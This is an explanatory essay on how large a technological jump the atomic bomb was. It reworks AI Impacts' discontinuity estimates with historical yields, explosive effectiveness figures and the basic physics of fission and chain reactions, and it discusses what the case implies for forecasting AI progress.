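# Nuclear weapons as a technological discontinuity: how large was the jump?

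## Why are nuclear weapons the standard example of a sudden technological jump?

A nuclear weapon is a bomb that takes its energy from the nuclei of atoms, whereas all earlier explosives used chemical reactions. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, compares nuclear weapons with earlier explosives in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, the common military high explosive. The best explosive was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and about 5 million times as effective by 1960.

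Most technologies improve in small steps, with each record ship or engine only slightly better than the last. Gradualism is the view that technologies nearly always improve this way, so a large jump needs a special explanation. People who want to show that large jumps do happen usually cite the atomic bomb.

### Explosives, fission and the chain reaction

An explosive releases stored energy so fast that the hot gas around it expands as a blast. In gunpowder or TNT, the energy comes from atoms rearranging into new molecules, while their nuclei stay unchanged. Engineers compare explosions by their TNT equivalent, which is the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT. They compare explosive materials by their relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of mass of the material. A kilogram of an explosive with a factor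 of 2 is equivalent to two kilograms of TNT.

Chemical explosives had improved slowly on that scale, from a factor of about 0.5 to about 2 in roughly a thousand years, according to Grace (2020) in *Discontinuous progress in history*. In an earlier post, Grace (2015) illustrated the same history with tree stumps. The weight of explosive needed to blow up one stump in the year 800 could have blown up a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later.

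The new energy source was fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus such as that of uranium or plutonium. Fission releases millions of times more energy than the reactions in a conventional explosive, according to the US Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*. It also releases neutrons, small particles without electric charge, which can split other nuclei and free more neutrons in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, and about eighty generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. In a real bomb, dozens of generations pass in about a millionth of a second.

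Whether a chain reaction continues depends on how many neutrons escape. In a small or thin piece of material, nearly all of them leave through the surface without hitting anything, and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material (material whose nuclei split readily when they absorb a neutron) that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. It is lower for a sphere than for a long strand, and compressing the sphere or surrounding it with a shell that reflects neutrons back inward lowers it further.

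A bomb therefore must hold its material below the critical point and then push it past that point very quickly. Little Boy, the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, did this like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, used a layer of ordinary high explosive to squeeze a single piece of plutonium until its nuclei were close enough together for it to pass the critical point.

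### From December 1938 to August 1945

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann came upon fission in Berlin in December 1938, when uranium they had bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. They sent the result to their colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had escaped to Sweden. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting, and they published their explanation in *Nature* in February 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics' *nuclear fission* page.

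Politicians heard about the discovery within months. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that research on chain reactions might lead to very powerful bombs. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* lists this letter directly after the discovery. A full-scale American effort was still two years away. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* traces much of the push for it to Britain, where in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees, realised that a bomb of pure uranium-235 (the rare, fissile form of the metal) was possible and wrote a memorandum to the government. The government then set up a committee, which recommended a large bomb project in July 1941. Roosevelt committed funds that autumn, shortly before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

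After that the work went fast. According to the National Park Service, the Manhattan Project, the American programme, officially began in June 1942 and employed over 130,000 people. An archival *Chronology* of the weapons programme gives the later dates. Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago produced the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The weapon laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, followed in March 1943. The first test explosion, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped the bombs Little Boy on 6 August and Fat Man on 9 August.

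Less than seven years separate Hahn and Strassmann's puzzling result from the Trinity test. The jump would still be large if secrecy had hidden a steady climb during that time. Grace found that even if explosive power had risen smoothly, each of those years would have brought around a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

### Measuring a jump in years

"A thousand years of progress" is an odd unit, and it comes from a definition. A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), is abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose the last record was x₀ in year t₀, the new record is x₁ in year t₁, and the measure had been rising by r units a year. The size of the discontinuity is then

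$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

If a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800, it has gained 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of ten years or less, counts those of 10 to 100 years as moderate, and counts those of at least 100 years as large. Subtracting the elapsed time is useful because a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in one jump scores zero.

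Bridges are a simple illustration of a technological discontinuity. The record for the longest suspension span (the distance between two neighbouring supports) grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year, according to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020). In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres. Its span was nearly double that of its largest predecessor, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken more than 130 years, but it took only two. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts the discontinuity at 132 years.

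That number looks a little more precise than it is. Record bridge spans follow neither a straight line nor an exponential curve, so the number depends on which stretch of history an analyst treats as the trend. The George Washington Bridge is one of five bridges that remained discontinuities under every straight line that AI Impacts tried. Three others were discontinuities under only some of those lines.

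### The search for other cases

People who study AI took up the question of sudden technological jumps because current systems are much more useful for predicting future ones if AI improves gradually than if it jumps. A record of how often other technologies have jumped gives them a first estimate of how likely AI is to do so.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a fairly informal search for jumps. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They also offered a bounty, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported as $50 to $500 for a strong historical example. Each case needed a measure with usable data, and they dropped many suggestions because they couldn't find one. They also excluded measures that anyone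 could contrive to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street.

In 2020 the project had 37 trends left (38 in some of its own counts), ranging from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. In these trends, 63 events produced a discontinuity of more than ten years. Many of these discontinuities came from short or noisy records, where a point well off the trend line is not very surprising. The researchers therefore also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events were both robust and large.

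| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
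| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
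| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The bomb's figure is more than three times the runner-up's, but it is not the highest in the whole collection. By the same method, the Eiffel Tower was some 10,000 years ahead of its time, and the researchers left it off the robust list. Record heights had barely increased since the pyramids, and when the past rate is close to zero, any sizable improvement equals thousands of years of progress. Slow progress before 1945 also enlarges the bomb's figure, although a 4,500-fold ratio would stand out against almost any trend. The figures also depend on the shape of the assumed curve. The growth of warships before the *Great Eastern* fits a curve steepening toward infinity better than it fits an exponential, and measured against that curve, the ship's 400 years shrink to 11 or 13.

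The larger weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it picked cases because they looked like jumps. Its methodology page calls the set "heavily skewed" toward large discontinuities. About a third of the trends contained a large robust one, and Grace treats that share as at best an upper bound on what a randomly chosen trend would show. Grace also expects errors in the details, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten. The skew prevents a reliable estimate of how common jumps are, but it affects the measurement of a single case much less. The bomb's place at the top is still provisional. When AI Impacts wrote up its method, it had not started or not finished investigating around fifty suggestions, and a bigger jump could be among them or among cases nobody had suggested.

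The survey also helps explain why nuclear weapons are the standard example. They are one of the few entries that almost everyone considers important and that also show an unmistakable break in the data. Fame and discontinuity are only loosely related. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many people credit with transforming the cotton industry, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. The *Great Eastern* was a huge leap in ship size, but it lost money for years and ended up laying cable.

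### Three positions on the jump

Nobody seriously disputes the factor of 4,500, but people disagree about whether it measures the right thing and what we can conclude from it.

On one view, the jump was as large as it looks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, calls the bomb the "marquee example" of rapid change after a technology crosses a threshold. Supporters of this view point out that nuclei store on the order of a hundred thousand times more energy per kilogram than chemical bonds. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, found a wide empty gap between the two, so even a crude first bomb would release far more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives. A single aircraft could now wreck a city, which had previously taken a fleet.

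Others think the figure for energy per kilogram overstates the jump, because armed forces care about how much destruction they can deliver to a target and at what cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though on thin evidence, and Christiano likewise estimates that nuclear and conventional explosives cost about the same for several years. Fleets of conventional bombers had already burned down cities. Several readers who replied to Christiano doubted that the United States could have beaten the Soviet Union with the few bombs and slow aircraft it had in the late 1940s. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, a few weapons with the yields of a first-generation arsenal would not defeat a large military force.

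A third group accepts that nuclear weapons were a sudden jump but denies that this tells us anything about other technologies. Christiano considers the arguments for a discontinuity much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, and adds that gradualism made no strong prediction about this case. Grace argues that the bomb replaced one natural source of energy with another of an entirely different scale, with no alternatives in between, and she sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

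A person can hold more than one of these views, and Christiano's short essay has something of all three. People who call the jump enormous and people who call it overstated may be using different measures, in which case figures on cost, damage and military strength can settle much of the disagreement. Whether the bomb was a special case depends on what caused the jump. Other technologies can attract vast budgets and wartime urgency, but the laws of physics rarely leave an empty gap of several orders of magnitude for a technology to jump.

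## How large was the jump in explosive power?

The relative effectiveness factors and dates of three explosives are enough to reproduce AI Impacts' estimate that the atomic bomb came about 7,000 years early. Gunpowder, the oldest known explosive, has a factor of about 0.5, and AI Impacts dates it to the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene has a factor of 1.8, the highest AI Impacts could find for any explosive before the bomb, and the estimate dates it to 1942. Fat Man, in August 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. It weighed about 4.6 tonnes and released as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

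### Counting the doublings

AI Impacts treats the trend before the bomb as exponential. From gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene the factor rose 3.6-fold, which is about 1.85 doublings. They took 1,142 years, or roughly 618 years each. From hexanitrobenzene to Fat Man the factor rose 2,500-fold, which is about 11.3 doublings. At 618 years apiece those would have taken nearly 7,000 years, and they took three:

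$$D = \frac{\log_2(4500/1.8)}{\log_2(1.8/0.5)} \times 1142 - 3 \approx \frac{11.3}{1.85} \times 1142 - 3 \approx 6{,}970 \text{ years}$$

In January 2015, Grace estimated that the jump was equal to "something like 6000 years" of progress at the earlier rate. Explosive power had doubled fewer than two times in the 1,100 years before the bomb, then more than eleven times in the jump itself. Rounding those counts to two and eleven gives 550 years per doubling and a total of 6,050 years. Both roundings lower the result, so 6,000 is better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

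The inputs are rough. Some tables give gunpowder a factor of 0.55, and using that figure adds about 560 years to the estimated jump. AI Impacts also left many explosives out of its data. A missing explosive could raise the baseline only if it was more powerful than hexanitrobenzene and existed before 1945, and AI Impacts checked that there were none.

The factors of 1.8 and 4,500 may not measure the same thing. Engineers rate a chemical explosive by its effects, such as how deeply it dents a steel plate, and the same substance can score differently on different tests. Nitroguanidine's scores range from 0.95 to 1.04. For a nuclear weapon, the factor is the total energy divided by the weight, and only about half of that energy goes into blast. Counting blast alone would therefore halve Fat Man's factor. That would remove one of the eleven doublings, or about 600 years, but the jump would still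 be very large.

### A baseline that may not have existed

Hexanitrobenzene is an odd choice for the best explosive of 1942. German chemists proposed a way to make it during the war and planned semi-industrial production, but this does not show that anyone had a working explosive in 1942. The main published studies of its structure and synthesis date from the 1960s onward. It is also sensitive to light, which makes it hard to use safely, and as of 2021 no manufacturer was using it in a production explosive.

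The explosives that armies had were a little weaker. In 1940 British chemists were trying to develop a more powerful bomb with RDX ("research department explosive"), which was about one and a half times as powerful as TNT, according to History News Network's *The Bomb That Went Off Twice*. The usual table value for RDX is 1.6 times TNT, and PETN, another high explosive of the period, has a factor of 1.66.

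Replacing hexanitrobenzene with PETN or RDX as the best explosive of 1940 makes the jump slightly larger, at about 7,500 years with PETN and 7,800 with RDX. Kristensen (2023), in *Discovery and structural elucidation of RDX and HMX*, traces work on RDX back to the late nineteenth century, and PETN is about as old. Dating the record to the 1890s instead of 1940 reduces each figure by a little over 300 years.

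The doubtful date makes little difference to the size of the jump. Lowering the baseline from 1.8 to 1.6 moves about a sixth of a doubling from the old trend into the jump, which already spans eleven doublings.

### Years of progress on a nearly flat line

The choice of trend matters far more. AI Impacts reports that the answer stays above 3,000 years if one assumes a straight line instead of an exponential, or if one keeps the exponential and drops gunpowder. For the straight line that is a huge understatement. The factor rose by 1.3 in 1,142 years, or about 0.001 a year, and at that pace a gain of nearly 4,500 would take almost four million years. (Grace had already noted that a linear trend gives a much more extreme result.)

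Dropping gunpowder has the opposite effect, because chemists developed the later explosives over a much shorter period. Nitroglycerin, which Ascanio Sobrero first made in 1846, has a factor of 1.54. Explosive power rose by less than a quarter of a doubling in the 96 years between nitroglycerin and hexanitrobenzene, and that trend puts the bomb about 4,800 years ahead. Starting instead from TNT, first made in 1863, shrinks the jump to about 1,050 years, but this overstates the rate of progress because TNT was weaker than nitroglycerin and never held the record.

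| Trend before the bomb | Years per doubling | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder (0.5) in 800 to hexanitrobenzene (1.8) in 1942 | 618 | 6,970 |
| The same, with gunpowder at 0.55 | 668 | 7,530 |
| Gunpowder (0.5) in 800 to PETN (1.66) in 1940 | 659 | 7,500 |
| Gunpowder (0.5) in 800 to RDX (1.6) in 1940 | 679 | 7,780 |
| Nitroglycerin (1.54) in 1846 to hexanitrobenzene in 1942 | 427 | 4,810 |
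| TNT (1.0) in 1863 to hexanitrobenzene in 1942 | 93 | 1,050 |

None of these figures is a forecast. A rate of one doubling every 618 years does not describe any actual period in the history of explosives. By this measure, the best explosive barely changed for a thousand years after gunpowder, roughly tripled in strength with the discoveries of the 1840s, and then barely changed again for a century. The step from gunpowder to nitroglycerin accounts for nearly nine tenths of the progress between 800 and 1942. AI Impacts did not test whether that step was a discontinuity, because it had not searched thoroughly for early data. No one would expect chemists to reach a factor of 4,500 around the year 8900 by continuing at the old rate, since chemical explosives in use today still have factors of about 2 at most.

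As with the Eiffel Tower, a nearly flat trend inflates the count of years, so the ratio of 2,500 is more reliable. Still, no reasonable choice of trend for power per kilogram makes the bomb look like ordinary progress, whether it was one thousand years early or seven thousand. For the bomb to fall below AI Impacts' threshold of 100 years for a large discontinuity, explosives would have to have been doubling in strength about every nine years, which is nearly seventy times faster than the long-run trend and ten times faster than the sceptic's trend from TNT.

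### The whole bomb or only the plutonium

The ratio of 2,500 also compares unlike things. The weight used for hexanitrobenzene is that of the explosive alone, while the weight used for Fat Man is that of everything the aircraft dropped, including the steel case, the firing equipment and the ordinary high explosive that compressed the plutonium. Only about six of the 4,600 kilograms were plutonium. AI Impacts acknowledges the mismatch and says it makes its figures "modestly understate" the effect of nuclear weapons.

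Whether "modestly" is fair depends on how one corrects the mismatch. One way is to use the total weight of each bomb. Grand Slam, the largest conventional bomb of the war, weighed about 9.9 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 6.5 tonnes of TNT, or 0.66 tonnes of TNT per tonne of bomb. Fat Man's yield per tonne was about 6,800 times higher. This correction nearly triples the ratio, adding only about one and a half doublings.

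The other way is to weigh only the explosive on both sides. In *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) puts plutonium at about three million times as explosive as TNT and two million times better than the best earlier explosive. Fat Man gives a similar figure for TNT. Its yield was 21 kilotons by the best estimates, and 21 million kilograms of TNT divided by six kilograms of plutonium is about 3.5 million. A two-millionfold improvement is about 21 doublings, or some 13,000 years at the old rate of 618 years per doubling. Counting only the explosive thus raises the ratio 800-fold but less than doubles the number of years, which is another reason to quote the ratio.

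Ord's figure suits the question of how much energy the new material held, and it is the starting point for the next question, why a nucleus holds so much more than a molecule. It is a poor guide to what an air force gained in 1945, because a lump of plutonium does not explode by itself and an aircraft had to lift the whole 4.6-tonne bomb. The figure is a better indication of how much lighter designers could still make the rest of the bomb, and they soon achieved a good deal of that reduction.

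### Grand Slam and Truman's statement

The public first learned the size of the jump on 6 August 1945, when the White House released President Truman's statement announcing the attack on Hiroshima. In the statement, which the National Constitution Center reproduces, Truman said the new bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT and more than two thousand times the blast power of the British Grand Slam, "the largest bomb ever yet used in the history of warfare".

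Those numbers were written before the bombing of Hiroshima, so they were not measurements of that explosion. A draft in Nebraska Studies' *Statement by the President of the United States* contains both, with a blank where the city's name would go. The War Department wrote the statement and submitted it to Truman on 30 July, a week before the attack, according to the editors' note to Truman's *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* (1945). The only atomic explosion before then was the Trinity test, two weeks earlier.

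The reported yield of the Hiroshima bomb, 20,000 tons of TNT, was too high. Physicists at Los Alamos knew this, according to *Hiroshima bomb's explosive yield less than reported* in Physics Today, which suggests that the figure may have come from the Trinity test. But Trinity tested the design of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, not that of Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb.

That difference in design also explains why the yield of the Nagasaki bomb is much better known than that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States exploded the Fat Man design at Trinity and again in two tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, where scientists could film the fireball's growth and analyse the radioactive debris. RERF, the Japanese–American foundation that studies the survivors, gives the Nagasaki yield as 21 kilotons, plus or minus 2. Little Boy had no such tests, and *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear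 explosions* (Malik, 1985) therefore relies on indirect evidence. Comparing the effects of heat and blast in the two cities gave about 15 kilotons, while pressure readings from canisters parachuted during the attack gave 16 to 17. Ord uses a lower figure of about 13.

At 15 kilotons, Little Boy was about 2,300 times as powerful as Grand Slam. A yield anywhere from 13 to 17 kilotons gives a ratio between 2,000 and 2,600. Truman's "more than two thousand times" is therefore correct, though perhaps by luck. His statement gave Little Boy's power as 20,000 tons, which is about 3,100 times Grand Slam's 6.5 tons. The War Department either rounded down very cautiously or divided by Grand Slam's full weight, including the steel, which gives almost exactly 2,000. In the second case, it overstated the power of both bombs and the errors largely cancelled out.

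Comparing total explosive power understates the jump from Grand Slam to Little Boy, because Little Boy was also lighter. It weighed 4.4 tonnes, less than half as much as Grand Slam, and was about 5,200 times as powerful per kilogram.

### Halifax, 1917

Before nuclear weapons, some accidental explosions were larger than that of any bomb. On 6 December 1917 the French cargo ship *Mont-Blanc*, loaded with munitions, collided with another ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, caught fire and blew up. The explosion, estimated at about 2.9 kilotons of TNT, killed at least 1,782 people and destroyed much of the city.

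The British committee that recommended a bomb project in 1941, code-named MAUD, expected a weapon as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT and considered the Halifax explosion the best available guide to its effects. The Nuclear Museum's text of the *MAUD Committee Report* lists the cargo of the ship that exploded as 450,000 pounds of TNT, 122,960 pounds of guncotton and 4,661,794 pounds of picric acid, an older military explosive slightly stronger than TNT. Weighting each by its relative effectiveness gives about 2.7 kilotons, close to the modern estimate. Destruction was almost complete for about three quarters of a mile around the ship.

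The bomb MAUD described would thus have been less powerful than the Halifax explosion. Ord reads the committee's prediction as about 3.6 kilotons, perhaps because that figure includes all the energy, while the 1,800 tons includes only the part that does damage. On either figure, the committee was recommending a bomb roughly as powerful as the accidental explosion of a single ship at Halifax.

The bombs of 1945 were larger, but not by much on this scale. Little Boy was about five times as powerful as the Halifax explosion, and Fat Man about seven times. Some rankings place the 1944 explosion of an underground bomb store at Fauld, England, slightly above Halifax, which would make these ratios slightly lower.

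The same calculation can be applied to the size of the largest explosions. In 1654 about 30 tonnes of gunpowder blew up in the Dutch city of Delft, equivalent to some 15 tonnes of TNT. From Delft to Halifax the largest explosions grew about 190-fold, doubling roughly every 35 years. At that rate, Little Boy's fivefold increase over Halifax represents about 82 years of progress. It came 28 years after Halifax, so the discontinuity is about 54 years, which AI Impacts would class as moderate. If the trend starts instead with the 180 tonnes of gunpowder that exploded in 1848 at Multan, in what is now Pakistan, the discontinuity is only about five years, and AI Impacts would ignore it. The early figures are crude and the list of explosions is surely incomplete, but whether this measure shows a jump at all depends on the starting point, whereas power per kilogram shows a large jump from every starting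 point.

Halifax deserves less weight than it first appears to, because the size of the largest explosion depends mainly on how much explosive is gathered in one place. That reflects shipping and storage more than the explosives themselves. The roughly 2,400 tonnes of cargo aboard *Mont-Blanc* produced a fifth of the energy of Little Boy, which weighed 4.4 tonnes and, unlike the ship, could be dropped on an enemy city.

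Deliberate explosions make a somewhat fairer comparison. The largest before Trinity was probably at Messines, in Belgium, in June 1917, when British forces detonated 19 mines containing a little over 455 tons of explosive in total under the German lines. A bomb of the Fat Man type was about 45 times as powerful, which is between the ratios for Halifax and Grand Slam. But Messines, like Halifax, shows what chemical explosives could do when weight was no obstacle.

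The ratio runs from about five to about two million, depending on what one compares:

| Measure | Before the bomb | In 1945 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, explosive material only | Best chemical explosive | Plutonium | about 2,000,000 |
| Energy per kilogram, complete bombs | Grand Slam, 0.66 times TNT | Fat Man, 4,500 times TNT | about 6,800 |
| Energy per kilogram, as AI Impacts measures it | Hexanitrobenzene alone, 1.8 times TNT | Fat Man complete, 4,500 times TNT | 2,500 |
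| Energy of one bomb | Grand Slam, 6.5 tonnes of TNT | Little Boy, 15 kilotons | about 2,300 |
| Largest planned explosion | Messines mines, about 0.46 kilotons | Fat Man type, 21 kilotons | about 45 |
| Largest explosion of any kind | Halifax, 2.9 kilotons | Little Boy, 15 kilotons | about 5 |

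## Did physics make a large jump unavoidable?

In early 1939, before anyone had produced a chain reaction, a physicist with pencil and paper could already have predicted much of the jump. The case for expecting a large jump combines four claims: nuclei hold far more energy than molecules, a chain reaction either runs away or dies out, a nuclear weapon can hardly be worse than planned except by costing more, and armed forces care a great deal about energy per kilogram. People often treat these as a single claim, but they differ in strength and explain different things.

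### Electronvolts and millions of electronvolts

Physicists measure the energy of single atoms in electronvolts. A chemical reaction releases only a few electronvolts, while the fission of one uranium-235 nucleus releases almost 200 million, according to La Radioactivité, a French educational site on nuclear physics.

A molecule of TNT weighs almost the same as an atom of uranium-235 (227 atomic mass units against 235), so a kilogram of either contains about the same number of particles. Each TNT molecule releases roughly 10 electronvolts when it explodes, while each uranium atom releases about 200 million when it fissions, so uranium should hold about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, uses a slightly lower figure of 17 kilotons for each kilogram of uranium that fissions completely, or 17 million times as much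 as TNT. Most of the difference is energy that doesn't contribute to the explosion, because particles called neutrinos carry it away or the fragments release it later by radioactive decay.

Grace suggests that the gap arises because chemical reactions use the electromagnetic force and nuclear reactions use the strong force, which binds the nucleus together. For fission this is only half right. The strong force holds the protons close to one another, but most of the energy comes from their electrical repulsion once the nucleus splits. La Radioactivité attributes about 165 of the 200 million electronvolts to the motion of the two fragments as they fly apart. The electrical energy of two charges, with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ protons, at a distance of $r$ femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre) is

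$$E \approx 1.44 \times \frac{Z_1 Z_2}{r} \text{ million electronvolts}$$

If uranium's 92 protons divide evenly and the fragments start about 15 femtometres apart, the formula gives roughly 200 million electronvolts. For two single charges a tenth of a nanometre apart, a typical spacing in a molecule, it gives 14 electronvolts. The nuclear energy is larger because the product of the charges is about 2,000 times larger and the distance is almost 7,000 times smaller.

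In December 1938, Meitner and Frisch had little more than rough estimates of this sort. Kaiser (2020) recounts in *Energy from Nuclear Fission* that such estimates were enough to convince physicists around the world, and soon politicians and military officers, that fission released energy on a different scale.

Hardly any materials have an energy density between the chemical and nuclear scales. Grace's table lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials, in megajoules. Gunpowder has 3, TNT 4.6, coal 24, petrol 44 and hydrogen 142, the highest chemical entry. The next entry is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at about 584,000, followed by uranium at about 81 million. Longer tables include a few materials in the gap, such as a theoretical metallic form of hydrogen at 216 and an excited state of the tantalum nucleus at about 41,000. Even with these, the largest gap between neighbouring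 entries is a factor of nearly 200, and nobody in 1945 could have made a bomb out of either material.

The table also shows that explosive power depends on more than the amount of energy stored. TNT holds less energy per kilogram than firewood, but it is the better explosive because it releases its energy almost at once and needs no oxygen from the air. Tritium has a large figure in the table but releases its energy far too slowly, since half of its nuclei take about twelve years to decay and no one can speed this up. A nuclear explosive had to release its energy in about a millionth of a second, and only a chain reaction could do that.

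### The multiplication factor

Each fission frees about 2.5 neutrons on average. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of 1945, lists four things that can happen to them. A neutron can split another nucleus, disappear into a uranium nucleus without splitting it, disappear into an impurity, or escape from the material altogether. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If a share p of the neutrons goes on to cause fission, then k is about 2.5p, and a chain that starts with $N_0$ fissions has after n generations

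$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

Everything depends on whether k is above or below one. The table follows a single fission through eighty generations, with k held constant.

| k | Fissions in the eightieth generation | Total energy released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | that of about ten fissions |
| 1 | 1 | that of about eighty fissions |
| 1.5 | 120 trillion | about 2 grams of TNT |
| 2 | 1.2 trillion trillion | about 16 kilotons of TNT |

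The chain with a k of 1.5 grows more slowly and would need about 57 more generations to match the last row. The chain with a k of 0.9 dies out. When k is below 1, one fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions. That is ten for a k of 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99, and even a hundred fissions release too little energy to notice.

This is why too little material gives no explosion. Once more than about 60 percent of the neutrons escape or otherwise fail to cause another fission, k falls below one. By contrast, a gram of TNT still explodes, with about a thousandth of the energy of a kilogram. Frisch and Peierls explained to the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that any quantity of uranium-235 above the critical size is explosive, and any smaller quantity is "absolutely safe".

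Frisch and Peierls knew that there was a critical mass but badly underestimated it. They put it at about 600 grams, whereas the modern value is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. They had overestimated how readily a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. Other estimates of the time varied widely, and according to *Statement Of The Problem*, an earlier chapter of Smyth's account, the critical size might well have turned out too large for any practical use. The physics of 1940 therefore gave good reason to think that a bomb would be enormously powerful if one was possible, but did not establish that one was.

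### Size and suddenness

Writers on discontinuities often attribute the bomb's jump to the chain reaction, which they treat as the textbook example of a threshold. AI Impacts disagrees and attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies. We can test these explanations by imagining a chain reaction without the energy gap, and the energy gap without a chain reaction.

The existence of a critical mass was not enough to make nuclear weapons thousands of times better than TNT. If fission had a critical mass but released only ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, the first nuclear bomb would still have arrived abruptly, but it would have been at most ten times better than TNT, and might have been no better once the weight of the rest of the device was included.

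Suppose that nuclear explosives had the same energy advantage over chemical ones but needed no critical mass, so that any pinch of uranium could explode a little. Inventors might then have started with weak devices and improved them year by year, since a technology with great potential can perform modestly at first. Grace compares this to jet-powered cars, which can in principle go much faster than piston-engined cars. The first jet car to take the speed record was only slightly faster than its rivals, and the large gains came afterwards.

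The atomic bomb did in fact start near its own floor. By Wellerstein's figures, Little Boy contained 64 kilograms of uranium in a bomb of 4,400 kilograms, and less than one kilogram of that uranium fissioned before the rest blew apart. The explosive power of the whole bomb, relative to its weight in TNT, was therefore

$$17{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.88 \text{ kg fissioned}}{4{,}400 \text{ kg of bomb}} \approx 3{,}400$$

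Little Boy released about one five-thousandth as much energy per kilogram as pure uranium could, but about 1,900 times as much as hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive in AI Impacts' data, which is rated at 1.8 times TNT. Counted in doublings, Little Boy lies roughly halfway between the best chemical explosive and the physical limit of fission. A bomb of Little Boy's weight would have matched the same weight of hexanitrobenzene if it had fissioned only half a gram of its uranium.

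The energy gap therefore explains the size of the jump. It was so large that even a heavy, inefficient first attempt outperformed earlier explosives by a factor of thousands. The threshold explains only why weaker nuclear explosives weren't in use in the preceding decades. Grace thinks that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and put a tiny effort into weapons each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, at some point, powerful ones.

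### Worse only by costing more

Early versions of a new technology are usually weak or unreliable. A few customers buy them anyway, because they are cheap or because nothing else does the job, and the makers improve them. This is a large part of why progress tends to look smooth. Christiano argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that nuclear weapons could hardly have developed this way, because the dynamics of a chain reaction make it difficult for a nuclear weapon to be worse in any respect except price. A weaker or less reliable bomb would not be much cheaper.

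Even the weakest nuclear bomb is expensive, because any nuclear explosion requires roughly a critical mass of fissile material and the factories to produce it. A bomb that fissions a tenth as much of its uranium still needs about the same amount of uranium. Progress before the first bomb would therefore lower the price of a bomb nobody could yet afford, without appearing on a graph of explosive power.

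Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass by a factor of about 77. For most inventions, an error that large would mean a disappointing product, but the bomb turned out both far more expensive and more powerful than they had expected. They had predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, and Little Boy's was about fifteen times that.

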